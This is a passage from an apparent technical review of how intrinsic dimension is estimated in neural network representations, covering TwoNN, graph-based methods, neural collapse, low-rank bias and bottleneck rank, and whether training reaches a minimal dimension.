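In a plane, r₂ is more than twice r₁ for a quarter of the points. In ten dimensions, this happens for only about one point in 1,000. It follows that the logarithm of r₂/r₁ has an average of 1/d, so with N points the estimate is

d ≈ N / (sum of ln(r₂/r₁) over all points)

Suppose four points have ratios of 1.1, 1.3, 1.7 and 3. The logarithms add up to 1.99, so the estimate is 4/1.99, or about 2. If the ratios were 1.01, 1.03, 1.07 and 1.15, the estimate would be about 16. Multiplying every distance by ten changes neither estimate, so TwoNN, like the participation ratio, does not depend on the overall size of the cloud.

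Facco and colleagues estimate the dimension by fitting a straight line to the distribution of the ratios. With 2,500 points, they obtained 2.01 for a Swiss roll and 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube. But a 20-dimensional dataset with extreme outliers gave only 6.05, because a few very large ratios dominated the fit. Leaving out the largest 10% of the ratios raised that estimate to 22.16 and hardly changed the other two.

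High dimensions are difficult for TwoNN because the ratios of second- to first-nearest-neighbor distances become so similar. The median ratio is 2^(1/d) in d dimensions, which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.007 in 100. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) applies TwoNN to image classifiers and treats estimates above about 20 as lower bounds. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the underestimate grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

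### Distances along a graph

TwoNN is a local method. The global estimates in the 2019 paper by Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues use a method from *Accurate Estimation of the Intrinsic Dimension Using Graph Distances* by Granata and Carnevale (2016). This method links each point to its k nearest neighbours and measures the distance between any two points along the shortest chain of links. On a Swiss roll, the chain follows the curved sheet and does not jump between its layers.

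The method then compares the distribution of these distances with that of distances between random points on a sphere. On a globe, the most common distance between two random places is a quarter of the circumference. As the number of surface dimensions, D, increases, the distances cluster more tightly around that value, with a spread near the peak of about 1/√(D − 1) radians. The peak is about a third as wide for D = 10 as for D = 2. The estimate is the value of D whose curve best fits the data around the peak.

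Most pairs of points have distances near the peak, so this method needs fewer points than older methods that rely on the shortest distances. Granata and Carnevale found that 1,000 points, or even 100, can be enough to recognise a ten-dimensional shape. If k is too large, some links cut across the folds of the manifold and the estimate is too high, while if k is too small, the graph splits into separate pieces. Changing k had little effect on the estimates for any of the datasets they tested.

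The choice of method can change the estimated dimension more than training does. For the same 1,032 images of handwritten "2"s from MNIST, earlier methods gave a dimension between 12 and 14, while the graph method gave about 5. The estimate fell to about 4 when Granata and Carnevale built the graph from a distance designed to ignore small distortions of an image.

### Noise, scale and stretching

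Part of the disagreement comes from small variations in the data. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. TwoNN estimated a dimension of 2 from random subsets of about 1,000 points. With more points, nearest neighbours were close enough for the noise to affect their distances, and the estimate rose. Measuring a representation with more inputs can therefore make it appear to have more dimensions.

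The same problem affects any test of the 2019 hypothesis, because SGD noise is supposed to shrink irrelevant activity gradually. Suppose a representation has two relevant directions with variance 1 and ten irrelevant ones whose variance falls from 0.1 to 0.001 during training. The participation ratio falls from 4.3 to 2.0, but the true intrinsic dimension stays at 12 because the representation still varies in all 12 directions. TwoNN's estimate is low when the points are sparse and higher when they are dense enough to reveal the remaining irrelevant variation.

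Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets and looking for a range of sizes over which it stays constant. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026) automate the choice of scale in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*. Their method starts from the TwoNN estimate. It finds the largest neighbourhood around each point in which the density appears constant, then re-estimates the dimension from the share of neighbours that lie within a fixed fraction of its radius. If a quarter of them lie within half the radius, for example, the dimension is 2. The new estimate changes the calculated densities, so the method repeats both steps until the estimate settles. In a test with 1,000 noisy points from a one-dimensional shape, this lowered the estimate from 2 to 1.

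Stretching a cloud of points can also lower its estimated dimension. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the example of a manifold with one coordinate multiplied by a large factor. A finite sample of it looks like a line, so its measured dimension is 1. A layer that undid the stretching would then seem to add dimensions.

Ansuini and colleagues produced this effect on purpose with the MNIST digits. For each image, they added one random amount of brightness to every pixel, which stretched the dataset along a single direction. The estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to 3, even though the images now varied in one more way. A network trained on these images still classified about 98% correctly, and the estimated dimension rose across its early layers, which did not happen in the network trained on the original digits.

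### Manifold capacity

Another approach measures how easily a linear readout can separate whole classes, treating the representations of each class as one manifold. The capacity is the number of classes per dimension at which a flat boundary has an even chance of separating a random half of the classes from the rest. If every class were a single point, the capacity would be Cover's value of two.

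Variation within the classes lowers this number. Suppose each class extends without limit along D directions of its own. The readout has to ignore all of these directions, or some members of the class would fall on the wrong side. With P classes in N dimensions, this leaves N − PD dimensions for separating the class centres. Setting P equal to twice that number gives

capacity = P/N = 2/(2D + 1)

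In a layer with 1,000 units, the readout could then handle 2,000 classes if each is a single point, but only about 95 if each varies in ten directions. If the spread of such classes shrinks towards zero, the number rises towards 2,000, although each class still varies in ten directions. A higher capacity can therefore come from classes with less spread as well as from classes with fewer dimensions.

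Cohen, Chung and colleagues applied this approach to deep networks in *Separability and Geometry of Object Manifolds in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Recanatesi and colleagues describe the trends in that paper as similar to their own, but a trend in capacity could reflect changes in the size of the classes, their dimension or both.

### Across layers, the dimension rises and then falls

Recanatesi and colleagues estimated the dimension of representations in the layers of two networks, a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST and a residual network (ResNet) trained on CIFAR-10. In both networks, the estimates rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. The estimates were on the order of ten, although the layers had up to thousands of units. As in their noise experiment, the estimates describe variation within a class.

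Ansuini and colleagues found a similar hump in 14 networks pretrained on ImageNet. In the ResNet and VGG families, the dimension within a single image category peaked at 100–120, about 20–40% of the way through the network. The true peaks are probably higher, because each estimate used only 450 images and TwoNN underestimates high dimensions. In the last hidden layer, estimates from images of all categories ranged from about 12 to 25.

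Schulte and Rügamer prove that the rising part of the hump cannot be a rise in true intrinsic dimension. Their theorem covers layers that never multiply a distance by more than some fixed factor. Such a layer can bend or stretch a line but cannot make it fill a sheet. Nearly all common layers meet this condition, including convolutions and ReLUs, and attention does too if its inputs are bounded. Yet Recanatesi and colleagues found that ReLUs multiplied the estimated dimension by about 1.16 on average.

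The estimates can still be informative, because the theorem concerns the limit of infinitely small distances, while a finite sample describes the cloud at larger ones. A layer can make faint variation visible at those larger distances, as in the brightness experiment. But given the theorem, a hump alone is not evidence that a network first adds true dimensions and then removes them. The theorem doesn't restrict how training changes a given layer, except that no layer can have a higher true dimension than the input.

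Linear measures can give a much higher dimension than TwoNN. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 principal components to cover 90% of the variance, but their TwoNN estimate was about 18. They also generated Gaussian data with the same covariance as this layer. Any measure based on the eigenvalues of the covariance, such as the participation ratio, would be the same for both datasets, but TwoNN gave a much higher value for the Gaussian data. They concluded that the network's representations lie on a curved manifold.

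### Language models show a similar hump

Schulte and Rügamer also measured three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They gave each model 10,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded the hidden vector at each passage's final token. They estimated the dimension with a version of TwoNN that also compares more distant neighbours, up to the 64th. The estimates rose strongly in the early layers and generally fell later.

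The true intrinsic dimension of a language model's representations is zero in every layer. The model's vocabulary is finite, so all possible passages can be listed one by one, and the model maps each passage to a single point. Any positive estimate therefore describes how the points are arranged at some finite scale.

In the early layers, the hidden vectors grew longer and moved apart. The distances to near and more distant neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought the ratios between them closer to 1 and raised the dimension estimates. The rise did not come from the number of coordinates, which was 4,096 in every layer, or from the average angle between the vectors, which changed little from layer to layer.

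The estimates closely followed the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which is high when the variance is spread evenly over many directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that TwoNN and its relatives mainly reflect this spread. But in the Gaussian test by Ansuini and colleagues, data with the same covariance gave very different TwoNN estimates, so the spread cannot fully explain them. TwoNN estimates and eigenvalue entropy can rise and fall together across layers even though neither determines the other.

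Schulte and Rügamer say that Cheng and colleagues, in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2025), interpret such patterns as a sign that the model is forming abstractions. Whether or not this interpretation is right, comparing layers does not show what training changed.

### Training can raise one layer's dimension and lower another's

Recanatesi and colleagues measured the same layers before and after training. They trained both networks with SGD, lowering the learning rate steadily from 0.01.

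| Network | Measure | Change in early layers | Change in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | local | slight rise | clear fall |
| Fashion-MNIST | global | rise | fall |
| CIFAR-10 | local | slight rise | clear fall |
| CIFAR-10 | global | rise | rise |

The last row is a problem for the claim that training lowers the dimension of representations. In the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the global dimension was higher after training in every layer, including those whose local dimension had fallen. The local and global dimensions differed greatly before training and were nearly equal afterwards. Recanatesi and colleagues suggest that the untrained network extracts only local features, which training then expresses across the whole representation. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. If it is right, whether training lowers the dimension depends on the scale at which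 it is measured.

Ansuini and colleagues compared a trained VGG-16 with a randomly initialized one. The untrained network had nearly the same TwoNN dimension in every layer, so training had raised the dimension of the intermediate layers and lowered that of the last hidden layer. The number of principal components varied across layers in a similar way in both networks. Researchers who used only this linear measure could have missed the effect of training.

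The result also depends on when in training dimension is measured. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the dimension of the last hidden layer dropped early in training and then slowly rose, although the network was not noticeably overfitting. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* by Li and Xu (2026) notes that Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) observed the opposite order in language models, an initial expansion followed by sustained compression.

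### Low dimension and accuracy

Among the 14 ImageNet networks, those with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to have a lower test error. The correlation was 0.94 overall and 0.99 among the five ResNets. These networks also differed in depth and design, either of which could affect both dimension and error. When Ansuini and colleagues trained the same VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from 50 random starting points, the correlation between dimension and accuracy was −0.003. They attribute the lack of correlation to small differences in accuracy between the runs, and conclude that differences in architecture account for most of the original correlation.

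They also trained a small network on MNIST digits with randomly shuffled labels. It learned all the training labels, but the dimension of its representations grew considerably in the second half of the network, almost to the maximum possible in the output layer. With the correct labels, the dimension fell towards the output. The training also differed, since the network with shuffled labels trained for 500 passes with momentum and the other for 200 passes without it.

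Even so, the result fits the idea that the task influences the final dimension, because random labels are the hardest to separate. It also suggests minibatch noise cannot guarantee a low dimension. But the experiment did not vary the noise, so it does not show whether noise contributed to the compression with the correct labels.

### Riemannian Dimension

Li and Xu use a new measure, the Riemannian Dimension, to study why networks work on new data. Put simply, their theory limits the gap between test and training loss to roughly

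√( (1/n) × sum over layers of (input width + output width) × effective rank )

where n is the number of training examples. The effective rank counts the directions in which a layer's input has enough activity to matter at a chosen resolution. In the full formula, each of these directions also adds a term that grows with the logarithm of its activity.

A direction counts towards the effective rank if

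λ × L × M² × R² ≥ nε²/2

Here λ is the squared activity along that direction, summed over the training examples, and L is the number of layers. M is an upper limit on how strongly the later layers amplify a change, R is proportional to the overall size of the weights, and ε is the resolution. Unlike the participation ratio, this count depends on size. For example, if R halves, a direction needs four times as much activity to count, so the effective rank can fall even if the hidden representation stays the same.

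Li and Xu trained fully connected networks on MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10. After a brief initial phase, the effective ranks fell sharply, and the Riemannian Dimension fell by orders of magnitude. Wider networks also ended with a lower Riemannian Dimension. Increasing the width of seven hidden layers from 64 to 4,096 units raised the number of weights from 6 million to 115 million but lowered the final Riemannian Dimension by about a quarter. By contrast, the effective rank of the last hidden layer was between 12 and 14 at every width.

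The ResNet results show that effective rank does not depend on the representation alone. The effective rank of the input images was 384 in the 20-layer network, 17 in the 44-layer network and zero in the 110-layer network, although the images came from the same dataset. The differences must come from the later layers' weights and the chosen resolution. In the last layer, the effective rank was 8 in all six ResNets, but this may only reflect how Li and Xu measured it. To save memory, they compressed the features to an eighth of their coordinates before computing the rank, so a layer with 64 coordinates could not score above 8.

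Li and Xu conclude that SGD with momentum implicitly favours a low Riemannian Dimension. The measure fell during training, but their experiments don't separate the effect of minibatch noise from that of weight decay or of gradient descent itself. All these networks were trained with a batch size of 128 and weight decay of 0.0005, and the Riemannian Dimension depends on the size of the weights.

### Few studies vary the noise

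The table lists the comparisons and training methods used in the main studies that measured dimension. It includes two studies from earlier sections, Farrell's thesis and the work on flat minima by Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown.

| Study | Measure | Training method | Before and after, or during, training? | Different noise levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recanatesi and colleagues | local and global intrinsic dimension | SGD | yes | injected noise; batch size without published data |
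| Ansuini and colleagues | TwoNN, principal components | various, including SGD with momentum | yes | no |
| Schulte and Rügamer, language models | TwoNN and related estimates, entropy | already trained models | no | no |
| Li and Xu | Riemannian Dimension | SGD with momentum and weight decay | yes | no |
| Farrell | participation ratio | RMSprop | yes | batch size |
| Chen and colleagues | local dimensionality of the outputs | SGD | yes | batch size and learning rate |

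The three studies that varied the noise used different measures, so their results are hard to combine. Farrell's participation ratios can fall because the variance along one direction has grown, and the local dimensionality that Chen and colleagues measured does not determine the dimension of the whole hidden representation.

The injected-noise experiment by Recanatesi and colleagues is the closest to the original hypothesis. But a local estimate of dimension can fall either because irrelevant activity has shrunk or because the network has stretched the cloud along a few directions. Reporting the variance along relevant and irrelevant directions would distinguish these explanations. Repeating the estimate with different numbers of inputs would show whether the difference between noise levels depends on scale.

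## Is the dimension reached the smallest that solves the task?

The smallest possible dimension depends on the task. If every direction of the input matters, as in the copying task described earlier, the hidden representation can't lose any dimensions, whereas a classifier has much more freedom to drop them.

### Ten classes in one, two or nine dimensions

A network that reproduces ten one-hot targets exactly (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others) needs a representation whose variance spans at least nine dimensions. If the readout has no bias (a constant added to each output), the hidden vectors need rank ten because the targets are linearly independent, but with a bias, rank nine is enough.

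Two dimensions are enough to choose the right class if the classes and their readout weights lie around a circle. With ten classes 36 degrees apart and all vectors of length 1, the correct class gets an output of 1 and its two neighbours get cos 36°, or 0.81. The same arrangement works for any number of classes.

One dimension is enough if the outputs have a bias. Suppose class k is at the position h = k on a line, and output j is 2jh − j². This equals h² − (h − j)², so the largest output is the one for the class closest to h.

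Arrangements in few dimensions leave less room between the classes. In *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) study how to place classes on a sphere of radius 1 so that the smallest distance from any class to the region spanned by the others is as large as possible. The table applies their results to ten classes. Its last column gives the squared length that the hidden vectors and the readout weights both need to give the correct class a probability of 99% under cross-entropy.

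| Arrangement of ten classes | Dimensions | Distance from the other classes | Squared length for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular polygon | 2 | 0.19 | 27.7 |
| Both ends of five perpendicular axes | 5 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Regular simplex (all classes equally far apart) | 9 | 1.11 | 6.1 |

The circle needs about 4.5 times as much squared length as the simplex, so a penalty on size, such as weight decay or the 2019 penalty on hidden activity, can favour more dimensions. But extra dimensions soon stop helping much. The best possible distance is exactly 1 in five to eight dimensions, and a ninth increases it by only 11%.

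### Neural collapse

Classifiers often end up with their class means arranged as a simplex. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of network on seven image datasets and continued long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. In the last hidden layer, the representations of each class's images gathered around their mean. Once the overall mean was subtracted, the class means approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, and the readout weights lined up with them. Papyan and colleagues call this pattern neural collapse.

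With ten classes, the angle between any two class means approaches 96 degrees and the participation ratio approaches 9. Reproducing one-hot targets exactly takes at least nine dimensions, which is also the most that ten points can span. These networks used cross-entropy, which does not require an exact fit. They removed the variation within each class, as the 2019 hypothesis predicts, but spread the class means over all nine dimensions.

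Neural collapse also describes representations of training images better than those of new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training set was associated with worse test performance.

Papyan and colleagues used SGD with momentum, minibatches and weight decay, so their experiments do not show which of these causes the collapse. The standard proofs do not rely on minibatch noise. They use the unconstrained features model, which treats the last hidden vector of each example as a free variable and optimises it together with the readout. A penalty on the vectors' squared length, or a constraint that fixes their length, keeps them from growing without limit.

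The argument is short for squared error with one example per class. Let the columns of H be the ten hidden vectors, W the readout and I the identity matrix, whose columns are the targets. The cost is

½‖WH − I‖² + (λ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²)

By the identity used earlier for noise in both layers, the lowest penalty for a given product M = WH is λ‖M‖∗, where ‖M‖∗ is the nuclear norm. The target's ten singular values are all 1. When λ is below 1, those of the best M are all 1 − λ, so the penalty shrinks all ten directions equally and removes none. The hidden vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and subtracting their mean turns them into a simplex.

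In this proof, the loss and the size penalty produce neural collapse without noise. Noise in both layers would add a similar penalty, so it could also contribute to the collapse. Other proofs also leave out minibatch noise, because they follow the gradient in infinitely small steps.

### Cheaper solutions with fewer dimensions

Neural collapse is no longer optimal when the model includes more of the network's layers. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) add layers with ReLUs between them and penalise the size of every weight matrix. If a linear map is a product of L matrices, the lowest possible penalty is proportional to the sum of the map's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. For large L, a small singular value adds nearly as much to the penalty as a large one, so the penalty is nearly proportional to the map's rank.

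The readout still needs ten independent vectors to reproduce ten one-hot targets. But a ReLU just before the readout can raise the rank, so earlier layers can have fewer dimensions.

Súkeník and colleagues construct such a solution with five features for ten classes. Each class activates a different one of the ten possible pairs of features. For example, one class has the activity (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The next layer has a unit for each pair, with a weight of −1 on each of the two features in the pair and 1 on each of the other three. The unit's input is −2 for its own class, 0 for classes that share one of its features and 2 for classes that share neither. These inputs have rank five. The ReLU changes −2 to 0, which raises the rank to ten, so a linear readout can recover every target exactly.

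The feature layer's activity has rank five, and its variance spans only four dimensions because the five activities always add up to 2. Neural collapse would give this layer rank ten. This difference grows with the number of classes, since five features form ten pairs but 20 features form 190.

The pair solution provably has a lower loss than neural collapse if there are at least six classes and four layers, or at least ten classes and three layers. The proof does not show that it has the lowest loss of all solutions. The best solution provably always shrinks each class to a point in the last hidden layer, so the penalty still favours removing variation within classes.

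Training often produced solutions of lower rank than neural collapse. The table shows the rank of the class means in the intermediate layers for ten-class tasks, where neural collapse would give a rank of ten.

| Network | Penalty | Rank reached |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer model with free features | on features and weights | 5–8 |
| Residual network with four added layers, CIFAR-10 | on the added layers and their input | 5–6 |
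| Residual network with five added layers, CIFAR-10 | ordinary weight decay | 8–9, in the third added layer |
| Residual network with five added layers, MNIST | ordinary weight decay | 5–7, in the third added layer |

The first row is evidence that the dimension reached is not always the smallest that solves the task. All ten runs used the same task and settings, and a rank-five solution exists, but some runs stopped at a higher rank.

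Ordinary weight decay also had to be strong. The CIFAR-10 networks in the third row used 0.08, 160 times the value Papyan and colleagues used on the same dataset. With very weak decay, the model sometimes reached neural collapse instead of a low-rank solution. Wider versions also reached neural collapse more often, even though its loss was higher.

In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2024) extend the result to cross-entropy, where neural collapse is not generally optimal either. They find that collapse is more common in the loss landscape than other configurations where the gradient is zero, and argue that this is why researchers see it so often. If they are right, the dimension a network reaches depends partly on how common each kind of solution is.

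### Doubling the width, adding classes and starting from a higher dimension

Recanatesi and colleagues based their claim of a minimal-dimensional manifold on two observations. The first was the width test described earlier, in which doubling the layers' width raised accuracy by 2.1% but barely changed the dimension. The dimension could be stable across widths without being the smallest that solves the task.

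Their estimates also measure the dimension of variation within a single class. The smallest dimension that solves the task is zero here, because a classifier can map every picture of a cat to the same point. The estimates don't change when a class's representations shrink evenly towards that point.

Second, Recanatesi and colleagues observed that training on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, did not lead to a significantly higher dimension than training on CIFAR-10. They do not show the data, but Farrell found the same in VGG-11, measuring dimension by the participation ratio.

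This result fits poorly with the idea that training reaches the smallest dimension that solves the task. Separating ten classes should take fewer dimensions than separating 100 classes of similar pictures, so the ten-class network has probably kept more than it needs. The comparison is not exact, because the two datasets contain different objects and the networks may differ in accuracy. Still, it suggests that the images or the architecture affect the dimension more than the number of classes does.

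Farrell also tested whether a network would keep extra dimensions if it started with them. The participation ratio has a gradient with respect to the weights, so ordinary training methods can increase it directly. Farrell first trained VGG-11 to raise the dimension of its layers without labels, then trained it to classify images. The dimension dropped after one pass through the data and then slowly rose. The pretraining had little effect on the final dimension and did not improve accuracy. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ten classes from ImageNet.

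This is better evidence than the width test because it shows that training removed dimensions present at the start. Farrell suggests that the final dimension may be optimal in some sense, but also gives two other explanations: training may be unable to use the added dimensions, or pretraining may have added unhelpful ones. Reaching the same dimension from two starting points does not show that a lower one would fail.

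The experiment does not show that minibatch noise is the cause either, because it has no full-batch comparison. The participation ratio may have fallen because a few useful directions grew, as in the earlier example with 101 units.

Another result from VGG-11 shows that the smallest dimension that solves the task also depends on whether the network has to classify new images. Once the network had been trained on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier could separate all the training images by about the twelfth of more than 30 processing steps, near the peak in dimension. But when Farrell fitted such a classifier to 80% of the images and tested it on the rest, its accuracy rose in later layers, where the dimension was lower.

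### Bottleneck rank

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, defines a minimum dimension for nonlinear functions, called the bottleneck rank. It is the smallest k for which the function can be computed in two stages, with only k numbers passing from the first to the second. For example, the absolute value of the sum of 50 inputs has a bottleneck rank of 1, because the first stage can add up the inputs and pass on the total. Both stages must be continuous and made up of finitely many linear pieces, like the functions that ReLU networks compute.

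Weight decay favours a low bottleneck rank in very deep networks. It penalises the sum of the squared weights. A layer can pass on k positive numbers unchanged by using a k × k identity matrix, whose squared entries add up to k. Over 100 layers, passing on five numbers adds 500 to the sum, and passing on ten adds 1,000. In a deep enough network, these layers add more to the sum than the two stages that map into and out of the bottleneck.

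Jacot proves that the smallest sum of squared weights needed to represent a function, divided by the number of layers, approaches a limit as the network gets deeper. This limit is at least the highest rank of the function's matrix of derivatives and at most the function's bottleneck rank. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) derives similar bounds for infinitely deep residual networks as a parameter of the cost goes to zero.

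For a finite training set, the smallest bottleneck rank that fits the targets is at most 1, whatever the task. A network can project the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, then bend the line through all the targets. Jacot shows that in a sufficiently deep network, the solution with the smallest parameter norm is close to rank 1, even if the function that generated the data has a higher rank.

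Larger datasets make such a solution steeper and more expensive, but this can happen slowly. If the true rank is k, the cost per layer of a rank-one fit grows at least in proportion to

N^((2/L)(1 − 1/k))

where N is the number of examples and L the number of layers. With 13 layers and a true rank of 4, a thousand times as many examples raise this lower bound only 2.2-fold.

In Jacot's experiments, gradient descent never ended below the true rank, even in very deep networks. A 13-layer network trained with weight decay on 500 examples of a rank-four function had representations of approximately rank four in its middle layers. Jacot suggests that training probably stops at one of many local minima, and that rank-one fits may be hard to reach because steep functions tend to correspond to narrow minima.

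This network reached a dimension that suits the underlying function but is larger than the training set requires. Such a dimension is useful for predicting new examples, and it may be what "minimal" should mean in the 2019 hypothesis. But the theory behind this result relies on weight decay and depth, not on minibatch noise.

The loss function can have a similar effect without weight decay. A classifier of bottleneck rank one sorts its inputs along a line, so no point can lie on the border of three classes. Jacot trained networks to separate four classes on a plane. Three-way borders appeared in two-layer networks but not in nine-layer ones, and weight decay made little difference. Jacot attributes the small effect of weight decay to cross-entropy, which already favours solutions that separate the classes with small weights.

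### Gradient descent can miss a lower-rank solution

In small ReLU networks, training can fail to find a low-rank solution that fits the data perfectly. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) studies a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs that has to fit two examples. The input vectors x₁ and x₂ have length 1 and form an angle between 90 and 180 degrees. The target vectors also have length 1 and are linearly independent.

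In one possible solution, the two units' weight vectors point in opposite directions, so the input weights have rank one, and each unit responds to only one example. But Timor and colleagues prove that if gradient descent in infinitely small steps starts from small enough weights and reaches zero loss, the input weights have rank two. Once one unit responds only to x₁ and the other only to x₂, each unit's weights can move only along its own example. Since x₁ and x₂ don't point in opposite directions, the weight vectors don't become opposite either.

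They also ran full-batch gradient descent 288 times from tiny random weights. The loss became negligible in 79 runs, and in all of those the input weights had rank two and were not close to rank one.

Minibatch noise would probably not change this outcome. When each unit responds to one example, the part of its weight vector perpendicular to that example affects neither the output nor the sharpness, so rank-one and rank-two solutions can be equally flat. Weight decay would shrink the perpendicular part, leaving one weight vector along x₁ and the other along x₂, so the rank would again be two.

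This is a counterexample only for the weights. Any perfect fit has to give the two examples linearly independent hidden vectors after the ReLU, so the hidden representation has rank two in either case.

Timor and colleagues also prove that deep ReLU networks with a single output tend to have low-rank weights if training finds the smallest weights that fit the data. For each weight matrix, they divide the largest singular value by the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This ratio is 1 only for a matrix of rank one. Suppose a three-layer network can fit the data with the squared entries of each matrix adding up to at most 4. Then, under mild conditions on the data, the average ratio in the smallest-weight solution with 30 layers is at least 0.93. Weight decay encourages such solutions, but the theorem does not show that SGD finds them.

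### Forcing a network to use fewer dimensions

We can test minimality more directly by limiting the dimension and checking whether the network can still do the task. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, trained an 18-layer classifier on CIFAR-100 with only ten units in its last hidden layer. Ordinary neural collapse arranges the classes as a simplex, which needs 99 dimensions for 100 classes. They fixed the lengths of the hidden vectors and readout weights, and multiplied the outputs by a large constant. The classes still collapsed to points, and the readout weights approached the best possible separation in ten dimensions. The settings that produced this arrangement also gave high test accuracy, so a network can classify these images without a simplex.

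Language models have to manage without a simplex, because they choose among many more words or word fragments than they have hidden units.

Forcing a network to use fewer dimensions can also help it generalise. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) used a recurrent network of 500 units to predict the next step of a ten-dimensional signal. Each signal was a randomly rotated copy of a three-dimensional dynamical system, plus noise. When the readout used all 500 units, the network learned the training signals but failed on new rotations and new systems. With a trained linear bottleneck between the recurrent units and the readout, it predicted both.

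Prediction errors fell as the bottleneck's width increased to ten, the dimension of the input, and rose slightly beyond that, so limiting the width to three would have made predictions worse. But the activity in the bottleneck remained approximately three-dimensional, like the underlying system.

Rajpal and Goodman kept the recurrent weights random and fixed, so these results don't show that SGD fails to compress a recurrent network. They trained only the bottleneck by gradient descent, using Adam, and fitted the readout by regression, and they did not vary the noise in the updates. Their follow-up, *Invariance before structure* (2026), uses the same kind of network and reports two forms of "compression" that appear at different times in training. One measures how well the representation predicts its own future compared with single units, and the other measures how little information it carries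 about the fixed network's settings, so neither is a count of dimensions.

*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) gives an example in which the recurrent weights are trained. The researchers wrote each recurrent weight matrix of a 128-unit network as a product of two thinner matrices, which capped its rank at a value between 8 and 32. During training, the effective rank fell further and ended well below that of the unrestricted network. They attribute the extra reduction to how gradient updates act on the two thinner matrices. If both versions perform the task equally well, the unrestricted network did not reach the lowest effective rank that solves it.

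Some dimensions that seem surplus may still be useful. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to find rewards by tracking their own movement. The dominant activity was low-dimensional and encoded location, and low-rank connections could account for it. The higher-rank connections helped correct errors in that location signal, which made the networks more precise and better at generalising. The smallest dimension that solves such a task therefore depends on how much error is acceptable.
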